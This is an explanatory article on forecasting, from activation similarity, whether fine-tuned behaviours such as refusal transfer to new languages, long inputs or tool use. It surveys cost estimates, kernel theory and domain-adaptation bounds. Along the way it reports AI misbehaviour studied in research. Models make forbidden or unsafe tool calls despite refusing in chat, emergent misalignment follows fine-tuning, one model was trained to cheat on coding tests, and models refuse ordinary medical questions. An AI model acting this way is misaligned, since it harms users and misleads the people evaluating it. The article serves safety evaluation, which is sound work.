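# Predicting where a trained behavior will transfer from the similarity of a model's activations

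## What is being predicted, and what would the prediction replace?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves in particular ways. Those examples cover only some of the kinds of input people will give the model. On other kinds, the trained behavior may hold up, fail, or appear where nobody wanted it. Developers can find out by testing each kind of input, but this is slow and expensive. Recent research tries to predict the outcome by measuring how similar the model's internal numbers, called activations, are on the training examples and on the new inputs.

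Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous medical requests, using only English chat messages as training examples. A hospital supplier then deploys the model in Swahili, gives it patient files hundreds of pages long, and connects it to tools that look up records and draft prescriptions. Will the model still refuse such requests?

### The terms

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand, called activations. Comparing whole inputs requires one list per input, so researchers pick one layer and one token position. They commonly use the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the entire request and is about to start its answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored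 numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, so the same prompt produces somewhat different activations afterward.

A training slice, such as English medical chat, is a part of the training data that shares a topic, format, language or system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts before the conversation). A deployment context, such as Swahili chat or a particular set of tools, is a kind of input or setting in which people use the finished model. The behavior rate is the share of responses in a context that show the behavior. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measures it in the usual way, by sampling responses to prompts from one domain and having a second language model classify each response.

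Transfer occurs when a behavior that training produced appears in a context absent from the training data. If a model refused 60 percent of dangerous Swahili requests before fine-tuning and refuses 60 percent afterwards, nothing has transferred, because fine-tuning did not raise the rate.

### Why nobody can assume the answer

Refusal varies a great deal between contexts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web and 43.9 percent in languages with little, such as Swahili.

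Giving models tools also weakens their refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, in plain chat and with tools available. One of its four domains was healthcare, with tools for retrieving patient records and drafting medication plans. Between 10 and 52 percent of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower in all eight of its models when the prompt supplied tools and told the model to use them. The gap also appears beyond small open models. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), with a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3 percent of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call in the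 same response.

Long inputs can shift refusal rates in either direction. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to 40 percent or less. The rise doesn't fit the expectation that trained refusal simply weakens on unfamiliar inputs, although the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals.

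The results show that refusal depends on context. They leave open whether this is because some contexts were missing from the training data, since outsiders do not know exactly what data most of these models were trained on.

### What exhaustive testing costs

Take twenty languages, three input lengths, four system prompts, five sets of tools and ten medical topics. That makes 12,000 contexts. System prompts belong on the list because they do change behavior: according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A hundred responses per context pin down a rate near 50 percent to within about ten points either way. Track twenty behaviors, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did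 for one OpenAI model, and repeat the exercise for five versions of the model:

12,000 contexts × 20 behaviors × 100 samples × 5 versions = 120,000,000 graded results

Whether a developer can afford the 120 million runs in the example depends on the price of each one. *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark of models that handle both images and text, used an automated judge to make 1,280,000 judgments (ten models, eight tasks, four languages, four prompt settings and a thousand items) for $1,191, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, the grading in the example would cost roughly $110,000, which a large developer could pay. Generating long chains of reasoning is more expensive. The 192,000 runs in *Don't Pass@k* (2025) took 7,445 GPU-hours, so 120 million similar runs would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours.

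Testing agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, costs far more still. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run, and estimates that running each test eight times would raise the total to about $320,000. At $1.84 each, the 120 million results would cost about $220 million. The case for forecasting is therefore much stronger for tool use and long tasks than for short chat answers.

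The multiplication leaves out the cost of writing the test prompts. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate of at least $500,000 for GDPval, a benchmark of expert-written professional tasks, compared with less than $1,000 for a machine-written substitute. Even large samples can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues, who analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely (about a one-in-ten chance) to turn up in a simulation of one million.

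Another way to reduce testing is to use fewer samples. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and reports that, on several widely used ones, fewer than a fifth of the items give nearly the same results as the full set. A forecast from activations would instead reduce the number of contexts tested. It requires some prompts from each context and one pass of each prompt through the network, but no answers have to be generated or graded. How many tests it can safely remove has to be measured.

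### What kind of forecast

The hardest forecast to make is a rate, such as that the model will refuse 60 percent of dangerous requests in Swahili. A ranking is easier, since it only requires predicting that the model will refuse less often in Swahili than in German and more often than in tool use. A yes-or-no forecast is about whether the refusal rate will reach a threshold, such as 90 percent, and it can be right even when the estimated rate is far off. A method that succeeds at one kind of forecast may fail at another. Ling and colleagues note that a reduced benchmark can preserve the overall ranking of models and still distort the gaps between their scores.

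On its own, a distance between activations can only rank contexts by how much the behavior is expected to transfer, because it is not in units of behavior. To convert the distance into a predicted rate of the behavior, the developer has to measure the behavior in a few contexts, called calibration contexts, and fit a line or curve through the results.

It also matters whether the forecast is made before or after training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code. It makes its forecast using the model's activations from before that fine-tuning, when there is still time to change the data. Mukherjee and colleagues forecast after training. They measure how often a fine-tuned model gives unsafe answers on the topic of its training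 data, and use that to predict how often it will do so on another topic. This requires a trained model, but the forecast is based on behavior already measured in that model.

Finally, the target may be a capability, meaning what a model can do, or a disposition, meaning what it tends to do. Developers test the two separately, and Anthropic covers them in different chapters, but they can be hard to separate in practice. Command R 7B, one of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, made a tool call on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The model also underused tools on harmless requests, so its apparent caution partly reflects how seldom it calls tools at all.

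### Near or far: which contexts to worry about

Most of this research is based on the expectation that a trained behavior weakens as contexts become less like the training data. A tester's main concern is then distant contexts if the behavior is wanted, such as refusing dangerous requests, because it may be missing there, and contexts close to the training data if the behavior is unwanted, because it will be strongest there. For example, Li and colleagues found that the closer a prompt was to the harmful training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be.

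The same training can have both kinds of effect. A model that learns to refuse dangerous medical requests may also start refusing ordinary ones. Developers would naturally look for this in ordinary medical questions in English chat, which are very close to the training slice. A developer who cares about both effects has to test both ends of the list.

The expectation can fail, though. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four commercial models declined ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o never declined in English or German, and declined most often in Zulu, in eight of 400 responses (2 percent). This is thin evidence, but the refusals were more common in a distant language than in the two near ones.

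### What a correlation of 0.5 or 0.7 means

Studies in this area mostly report their success as a correlation. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely points fall along a straight line. Here each point is a context, plotted by its distance and its behavior rate. For each context, the difference between its distance and the average distance is multiplied by the difference between its behavior rate and the average rate. r is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on order. If refusal falls as distance grows, the correlation is negative, but −0.7 is as useful as 0.7.

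If distance and behavior roughly follow a joint normal distribution, ranking two randomly chosen contexts by distance gives the right order about two times in three at a correlation of 0.5 and about three times in four at 0.7, compared with one in two by chance. A straight-line forecast of the behavior's rate has a typical error 13 percent smaller at 0.5, and 29 percent smaller at 0.7, than predicting the average rate for every context. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore decent guidance on which contexts to test first, but it doesn't justify leaving any particular context untested.

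Published results fall around this range. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) predicted how training a model on one value, such as a rule of conduct, would change how far it followed others. The best activation-based methods reached a Spearman correlation of 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. These correlations correspond to ordering roughly 65 percent and 52 percent of pairs correctly.

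Li and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of −0.73, but they computed it on groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Averaging within groups removes noise, so the correlation for single prompts would probably be weaker.

The choice of correlation coefficient also affects how strong a prediction looks. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained behaviors under various system prompts and tested whether a prompt's distance from the model's default setting predicts how narrowly the behavior stays confined to that prompt. The Pearson correlation was 0.72 and the Spearman 0.60 for one model, and they were 0.59 and 0.47 for another. With only 15 training prompts per behavior, one or two extreme prompts can raise the Pearson correlation even if distance predicts the order of the others no better.

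### A toy case

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the ones in this example have two. Three English training prompts give the activations (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 4). Their mean, or centroid, is (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5. The distance used here is one minus the cosine similarity, which is one choice among several. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by both lengths. For a Swahili context with mean activation (0, 5), the similarity to the English centroid is (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.60, so the distance is 0.40.

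| Context | Mean activation | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) | Distance | Refusal when tested (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long patient file | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 | 85% |
| Swahili chat | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Tool use | (4, −3) | 7/25 = 0.28 | 0.72 | 50% |

The forecast is that refusal will be strongest on the long file, weaker in Swahili and weakest with tools. A developer who can test only one context should test tool use. If the concern were an unwanted side effect of the same training, the developer should test the long file first.

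In the invented results, the forecast orders two of the three pairs of contexts correctly but swaps Swahili and tool use. The Spearman correlation is −0.5. The Pearson correlation for the same three contexts is −0.81, which sounds much better.

Now suppose the developer tests only the long file and tool use, and draws a straight line between the two results. For Swahili, at a distance of 0.40, the line predicts a refusal rate of about 66 percent, but the true rate is 44 percent. If release requires 60 percent, the developer releases the model without testing it in Swahili, where its refusal rate is too low. This error is a false reassurance, in which the distance makes a context look safe but the behavior doesn't transfer as predicted. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a context looks distant but the behavior transfers as wanted, so the developer runs an unnecessary test.

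## Why would similar activations mean that a behavior transfers?

The toy forecast assumed that refusal would be strongest where the activations are most like those of the training examples. One argument for this is that a training step changes a network's output most on inputs whose activations resemble those of the training examples. Another comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. The theory limits how much the error can rise when the two kinds of data are hard to tell apart. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but their conditions hold only partly, or not at all, for a large language model.

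### What one training step does to a new input

In a very simple model, a network turns an input x into a list of activations h(x). A readout multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, giving the output f(x) = w·h(x), where w is the list of weights and the dot denotes this inner product. In this example, the output is a refusal score, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse, and training changes only the weights w.

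For training example i, the residual rᵢ is the score the developer wants minus the score the model gives. The squared loss is the sum of ½rᵢ² over the examples. Its gradient with respect to w is −Σ rᵢ h(xᵢ), and gradient descent moves the weights a small way in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate η:

new w = w + η Σ rᵢ h(xᵢ)

The output at a new input x′ is the inner product of the weights with h(x′), so it changes by

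change in f(x′) = η Σ rᵢ (h(xᵢ)·h(x′))

Each training example therefore moves the new output in proportion to the model's error on that example (the residual) and to the inner product of the example's activations with the new input's activations. If all n residuals equal r, the sum reduces to η × n × r × (c·h(x′)), where c is the centroid of the training activations. Ranking contexts by their inner product with the centroid then exactly matches ranking them by the training step's effect.

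The three English training prompts from the toy case had activations (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 4), with centroid (4, 3). With residuals of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move by 0.01 × (12, 9) = (0.12, 0.09). The refusal score rises by 0.72 on the long patient file at (3, 4), by 0.45 in Swahili at (0, 5) and by 0.21 with tools at (4, −3). Cosine similarity gave the same order. The score would not change in a context whose activation is at right angles to the centroid.

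The order can change if the residuals are unequal. Suppose the model overshoots the first target by 1, falls short of the second by 2 and gets the third exactly right. The prompts and their centroid are the same as before, but the weights now move by 0.01 × (5, 1). The scores rise by 0.19 on the long file, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.17 with tools, so tool use moves from last place to nearly level with the long file. New prompts should therefore be compared with a sum that weights each training example by its residual. Examples the model already gets exactly right drop out of that sum, although they still count in an ordinary mean.

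Replacing the inner product with cosine similarity causes another mismatch, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vectors. If the tool-use activations were three times as long, at (12, −9), their cosine distance would still be 0.72, but their score would rise by 0.63, more than the rise in Swahili. The formula also gives only the change in the score, so a developer needs to know each context's starting score to forecast how often the model will refuse.

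Taking many steps weakens the argument less. The residuals shrink at different speeds, but as long as the activations stay fixed, the total change in the weights is still a sum of training activations, each weighted by its accumulated residual.

### From one layer to a whole network

Fine-tuning usually changes weights in many layers. The same calculation works for a small training step if we replace h(x) with the gradient of the output with respect to every trained weight. This gradient is a list of how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If training changes only the readout, the gradient is h(x), and the kernel is the inner product of activations used above.

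For a single token position, the gradient for a deeper layer's weights is the product of the activations a entering the layer and the sensitivity s of the model's final output to the layer's output. The layer's contribution to the kernel for two inputs is therefore (a·a′) × (s·s′). Comparing activations measures only the first factor. Two prompts can have nearly identical activations at a layer, yet training on one can have little effect on the other because later layers use the layer's output differently. If s·s′ is negative for such a pair, the update to this layer pushes the two final outputs in opposite directions.

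The kernel describes training exactly only under idealized conditions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists these conditions, which include infinitely wide layers, an infinitesimal learning rate and "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their initial values. No real language model meets them, so the kernel only approximates real training, and its usefulness depends on how accurate that approximation is.

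Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether the kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning, whether a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same throughout training. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all three criteria, though the researchers set the thresholds by hand. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 88.3 percent accuracy and fine-tuning reached 89.0 percent. On a task that involved sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0 percent and fine-tuning reached 80.3 percent.

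Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the wording of the prompts. The approximation works when the prompt makes the task resemble the blank-filling the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning has little to change. For the question-sorting task, the prompt was only a colon. By the same reasoning, the learning argument should be more reliable when fine-tuning strengthens something a model already does, such as refusing, than when it teaches something new. This extrapolates from a small model and very short training.

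The optimizer matters too. Developers commonly train language models with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training this amounts to keeping only the signs of the training example's gradient, which changes the kernel. They also cite work finding that no kernel describes the later stages of training with Adam when batches are large.

Recent theory has not removed these limits. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses a kernel for the output head, the last part of the network, and checks lazy training on LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) points out that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how they learn new features. If fine-tuning does change the shape of the activations, distances measured beforehand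 no longer describe the network. Forecasts made before training, such as Li and colleagues' forecast of emergent misalignment, are most vulnerable to this problem.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

The other argument applies to a finished classifier, however its developer trained it. The developer has labeled examples from a source domain, and only unlabeled inputs from a target domain. How often will the classifier be wrong in the target domain? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, apart from a term for sampling noise,

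target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the source domain. The divergence depends on a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

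The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint classifier, h*. The trained classifier can be wrong on a target input only if h* is wrong there or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target domain exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 5 percent, half the divergence equal to 10 percentage points and a λ of 4 percent, the target error is at most 19 percent.

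Measuring λ requires labels from the target domain, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a source classifier. They tested their theory on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and treated λ as negligible because positive words tend to be positive whatever the product. It is harder to judge whether λ is negligible for refusals. λ is small if one rule for what to refuse suits both chat and tool use, but large if similar requests call for refusal in one setting and help in the other.

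Computing the divergence over all pairs of classifiers is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it. They mix inputs from the two domains, train a classifier to tell which domain each came from, and measure its error e on inputs held out from training. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the formula for the result, called the proxy A-distance:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

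The distance is 0 if the domain classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 if it is always right. An error of 5 percent gives a distance of 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. If the source error and λ are also 5 percent each, adding them to half the distance, 0.9, gives a bound on the target error of 100 percent, which holds for any classifier. Even if both were zero, the domain classifier would have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time for the bound to fall below 50 percent. The true bound is even looser, because the proxy tends to underestimate the divergence.

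Contexts for language models probably fall in this useless range. A model that answers Swahili prompts in Swahili has to represent the language in its activations, so a classifier can detect it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that high-dimensional data often contain information that distinguishes the domains but has no bearing on the right answer, and several thousand activations can easily hold such information. A domain classifier might separate English chat from both Swahili and tool use almost perfectly. Swahili and tool use would then both be near the maximum distance from English chat, whether or not the model still refuses in those contexts.

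Even so, ranking domains by distance can be informative when the bound is too loose to be useful. In the Amazon experiment, the distance term alone was well above one half when the classifier had trained on book or DVD reviews and was tested on clothing reviews, so the bound was of little use as a guarantee. But classifiers trained on more distant domains did make more errors on clothing. Forecasts from activations depend on rankings of this kind, although the theorem does not guarantee that they will hold.

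The bound also assumes that the deployment data is fixed, but the mix of contexts can change. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, extends it to settings that alternate between calm and crisis. The change in overall error is the change in the crisis share multiplied by the difference in error between the two states. The same calculation works for languages. If a model fails on 2 percent of English requests and 12 percent of Swahili ones, and Swahili grows from 10 to 40 percent of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by 3 percentage points even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. On 25 years of stock-index data, Poudel's penalty, calculated in hindsight, had a Spearman correlation of 0.729 with the actual gaps. Estimates from the training data alone had no significant correlation with them, because the timing of crises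 could not be predicted from that data.

### Why no estimate works for every kind of shift

Even a better distance would not remove the need for λ or something like it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that perfect knowledge of the labeled source data and the target inputs is not enough to determine a classifier's target accuracy. Determining it also requires an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to settle how the right answers depend on the inputs in the target domain.

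One common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same chance of having a given label. Another is label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

Suppose a filter flags a medical request as dangerous whenever it mentions a dose. Of 100 requests in the training data, 50 are dangerous, and 45 of those mention a dose. 15 of the 50 harmless requests also mention one, so the filter makes 20 errors. At a new clinic, only 36 of 100 requests mention a dose, and nobody has labeled which requests are dangerous.

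This could be covariate shift, where the clinic's patients ask about doses less often but a request that mentions one is as likely to be dangerous as before. A quarter of the 36 flagged requests are then harmless and an eighth of the other 64 are dangerous, so the filter makes 17 errors. Or it could be label shift, where the clinic gets only 10 dangerous requests and people word each type as before. The filter then misses one dangerous request and flags 27 of the 90 harmless ones, making 28 errors.

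| Per 100 requests | Mention a dose | Harmless but flagged | Dangerous but missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| New clinic, covariate shift | 36 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| New clinic, label shift | 36 | 27 | 1 | 28 |

The filter receives the same input in both cases, a request that does or does not mention a dose, so any method that correctly estimates 17 errors under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift. Garg and colleagues prove this for a case with two overlapping bell curves, where the two assumptions give different errors for every possible classifier. They also propose an accuracy estimator that works well on many real datasets, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

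Their version of covariate shift also requires the source data to include the kinds of inputs found in the target. Swahili prompts don't meet this condition if the training set was entirely English, and reweighting the English examples cannot make up for the missing Swahili ones.

A small distance between domains does not always make up for an assumption as weak as covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source domain contains the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target domain contains the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No input changes its label, so covariate shift holds, and with many points the distance between the domains is tiny. Yet a threshold classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on almost the whole target, and λ,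 the smallest sum of source and target error that any threshold classifier can reach, is close to 1.

Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the labels and a few input features can change together, while the other features keep the same relation to those labels and features. If the other features are informative enough, the unlabeled inputs determine the model's accuracy on the target data. A developer would still have to argue for this assumption in each case.

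### Aligned activations with opposite answers

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample to the idea that a good internal representation would avoid the trouble with raw inputs. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 in the upper half of that range. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere, so λ is 0.

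If the network now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets lie evenly between 0 and 1, and any distance between them is zero. But the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier that uses this representation is therefore right on one domain where it is wrong on the other, so its two error rates add up to 100 percent. If it is perfect on the source, it is wrong on every target input. λ has gone from 0 to 1, and this change can't be detected from the unlabeled data.

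Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model with aligned representations must make some errors whenever the labels occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose a model should refuse half of the requests in one context and a tenth in another. If its activations have the same distribution in both, it will refuse equally often in both, so at least one of the rates will be wrong. In their digit-recognition experiments, training a network to align the two domains raised target accuracy within the first ten iterations. After that, target accuracy gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising.

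A similar ambiguity arises when two features fit the training data equally well. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes two representations that both give perfect source accuracy and perfect alignment, but only one of them works on the target. If every dangerous request in a training set mentions a dose, a model could learn to refuse dangerous requests or to refuse any request that mentions a dose, and we couldn't tell from that training set which it had learned.

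Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that these cases are possible but mostly unrealistic, because the true labels are rarely the worst possible ones for the classifier. Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first as much as possible on the source data and disagree as much as possible on the target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. If the critic's labels were the true ones, the classifier's error would rise by exactly that amount from source to target. The method assumes that the true labels give a discrepancy no larger than that of the worst simple critic, such as a linear function of the network's features. The bound on the target error is then the source error plus the critic's discrepancy, plus a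 term for sampling noise.

This is stricter than checking whether a classifier can separate the domains. The critic has to disagree on the target while still agreeing on the source, and a simple function often can't do that even when the domains are fully separable.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. For networks that weren't trained to make the domains look alike, the version that uses the classifier's output scores held in 98.9 percent of cases. Four standard accuracy estimators avoided overestimating accuracy in only 12 to 30 percent of cases, and their overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. However, the bound was less precise, missing the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the estimators. For networks that were trained to make the domains look alike, the bound held in only 75 percent of cases. The researchers had expected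 this, because such training also removes the differences that a critic could use.

### When the behavior has no correct answer

Most of this theory is about accuracy, which compares an output with a right answer that comes from outside the model. But whether a model shows a disposition, such as refusing, flattering or writing at length, depends only on the model, the prompt and the randomness in sampling. If two contexts produced the same distribution of complete internal states, the behavior would occur at the same rate in both, and λ would be unnecessary. In the counterexample with aligned representations, the classifier behaves identically in the two domains, and only the right answers differ.

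Part of the impossibility result therefore applies only to forecasting whether the model will do the right thing, not to forecasting what it will do. For refusals, someone still has to decide which Swahili requests are dangerous, and for a trait such as flattery, someone has to define what counts as flattery.

Let g be the probability that the model shows the behavior from a given internal state. Because g lies between 0 and 1, the rates of the behavior in two contexts can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of states in the two contexts. When the contexts are easy to separate, this distance is close to 1, so the rates could differ by nearly 100 percentage points and the bound is as uninformative as the earlier one.

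Researchers also compare single vectors, or only their means, rather than complete internal states. Two prompts with the same vector can differ elsewhere in the network. An agent's later actions also depend on tool results that did not exist when the researcher recorded the vector. Forecasting behavior from these vectors requires assuming that the same vector leads to the same behavior in both contexts, which is the covariate shift assumption again, with behavior in place of the correct label.

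In the simple readout, the difference between two contexts' average scores is the inner product of w with the difference between their centroids, so only distance along w matters. Suppose the weights started at zero and training moved them to (0.12, 0.09), as in the first example. The training centroid (4, 3) then has a score of 0.75. Contexts centered at (1, 7) and (4, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 5 from it, but the first has a score of 0.75 and the second has a score of 0.30. A developer can't tell these contexts apart by distance alone, and needs to know which direction in the activations drives the behavior.

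## How is the distance between training data and a deployment context measured?

Developers usually don't know in advance which direction in the activations drives a behavior. Most studies therefore compute a general distance between two sets of activations and check afterwards whether it predicts the behavior. Computing it requires choosing a model, a layer, a token position, a number of samples, and which common mean to subtract, if any. Each choice can change which contexts look close.

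### Choices to make before computing a distance

Like Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues forecast transfer from activations recorded before fine-tuning, but further training can change the distances between contexts. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt describing a playful mentor started at a cosine distance of 0.022 from the default setting. After they trained the model to answer under that prompt as it would by default, the distance fell to 0.0014. Behaviors they then trained under the prompt spread more widely to other prompts. Activations from the finished model reflect such changes, so they are a better basis for deciding what to test before release.

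Using the last prompt token requires no generated answer, but a single position is sensitive to how the prompt ends. Li and colleagues averaged over the response instead when they studied the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also averages over all the response tokens, which covers more of what the model computes while answering. However, this method requires generating responses for each new context, which is some of the work the forecast is meant to avoid.

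Averaging over the prompt avoids that cost but makes similarity depend on length. The activations of different tokens share a large common component. Averaging cancels out the differences between tokens but leaves this component, so averages over long texts all end up close to it and to each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the similarity to expect from two unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

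expected cosine similarity ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

Here ρ is the total variance of the token activations divided by the squared length of their common mean. In a simulation with random vectors, Mitra and Kumar used values that make ρ about 41. The formula then gives a similarity of 0.20 for two ten-token texts and 0.96 for two 1,000-token texts, even though the vectors are only noise around a shared mean. The effect also appears in real texts, whose tokens are not independent. In the language model Mistral-7B, the ratio of sentence lengths accounted for 23 percent of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33 percent for German. A long patient file could therefore look close to the training data just because it is long.

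Averaging over tokens can still be the better choice. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studies Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so every context would look equally close if distance were measured from them. The averages over tokens had an average similarity of 0.453.

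Zhao and colleagues average the distance over layers in the middle of the network (11 to 19 of 36 in one model). They reason that early layers mostly encode the wording of the system prompt and that late layers increasingly specialize in predicting the next token. To check this, they took a model trained to cheat on coding tests and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model. Replacing early or late layers did not reduce the cheating, but replacing layer 16 at the tokens that open the answer cut it from 72 to 46 percent.

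Li and colleagues instead computed the correlation between distance and harmfulness at every layer and reported the strongest. Many layers gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on a single layer, but choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the reported correlation somewhat too strong. A developer would have to choose the layer using some calibration contexts and check it on others.

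The common component also narrows the range of cosine distances. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the centroids of clusters of activations from a small language model had an average cosine similarity of 0.362. Subtracting the overall mean, a step called centering, reduced it to 0.002. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella center before computing any similarity, partly because a few dimensions with very large values can otherwise dominate it.

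Centering can change the order of contexts by distance as well as spread them out. In the toy case, the training centroid was (4, 3), and tool use at (4, −3) was farther from it than Swahili at (0, 5). Suppose the average activation over general text is (2, 2). Subtracting it moves the training centroid to (2, 1), Swahili to (−2, 3) and tool use to (2, −5). Swahili is now the farthest context, with a cosine distance of 1.12 compared with 1.08 for tool use. This order happens to match the invented refusal rates, but with a general average of (1, 1), tool use would have stayed farthest. The mean has to come from a broad set of inputs, because a mean taken only from the training data would move the training centroid to zero, which has no direction.

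Whether centering improves forecasts is an open question. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares distances between demographic groups in a model's activations with survey data. Centering raised the correlation over all pairs of groups from 0.185 to 0.301. But when only pairs of the same type were compared, centering lowered the correlation for all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

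Small samples make contexts look farther apart than they are. If two sets of n and m inputs come from the same distribution with total variance V, the expected squared distance between their centroids is V × (1/n + 1/m) rather than zero. With 50 inputs on each side this is V/25, and with 1,000 it is V/500. A developer should therefore use the same number of inputs for every context, or subtract the expected error. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, so any difference between two centroids came from the prompts. Inputs can't be matched this way when contexts differ in topic, but translations come close when they differ in language.

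### The main distances

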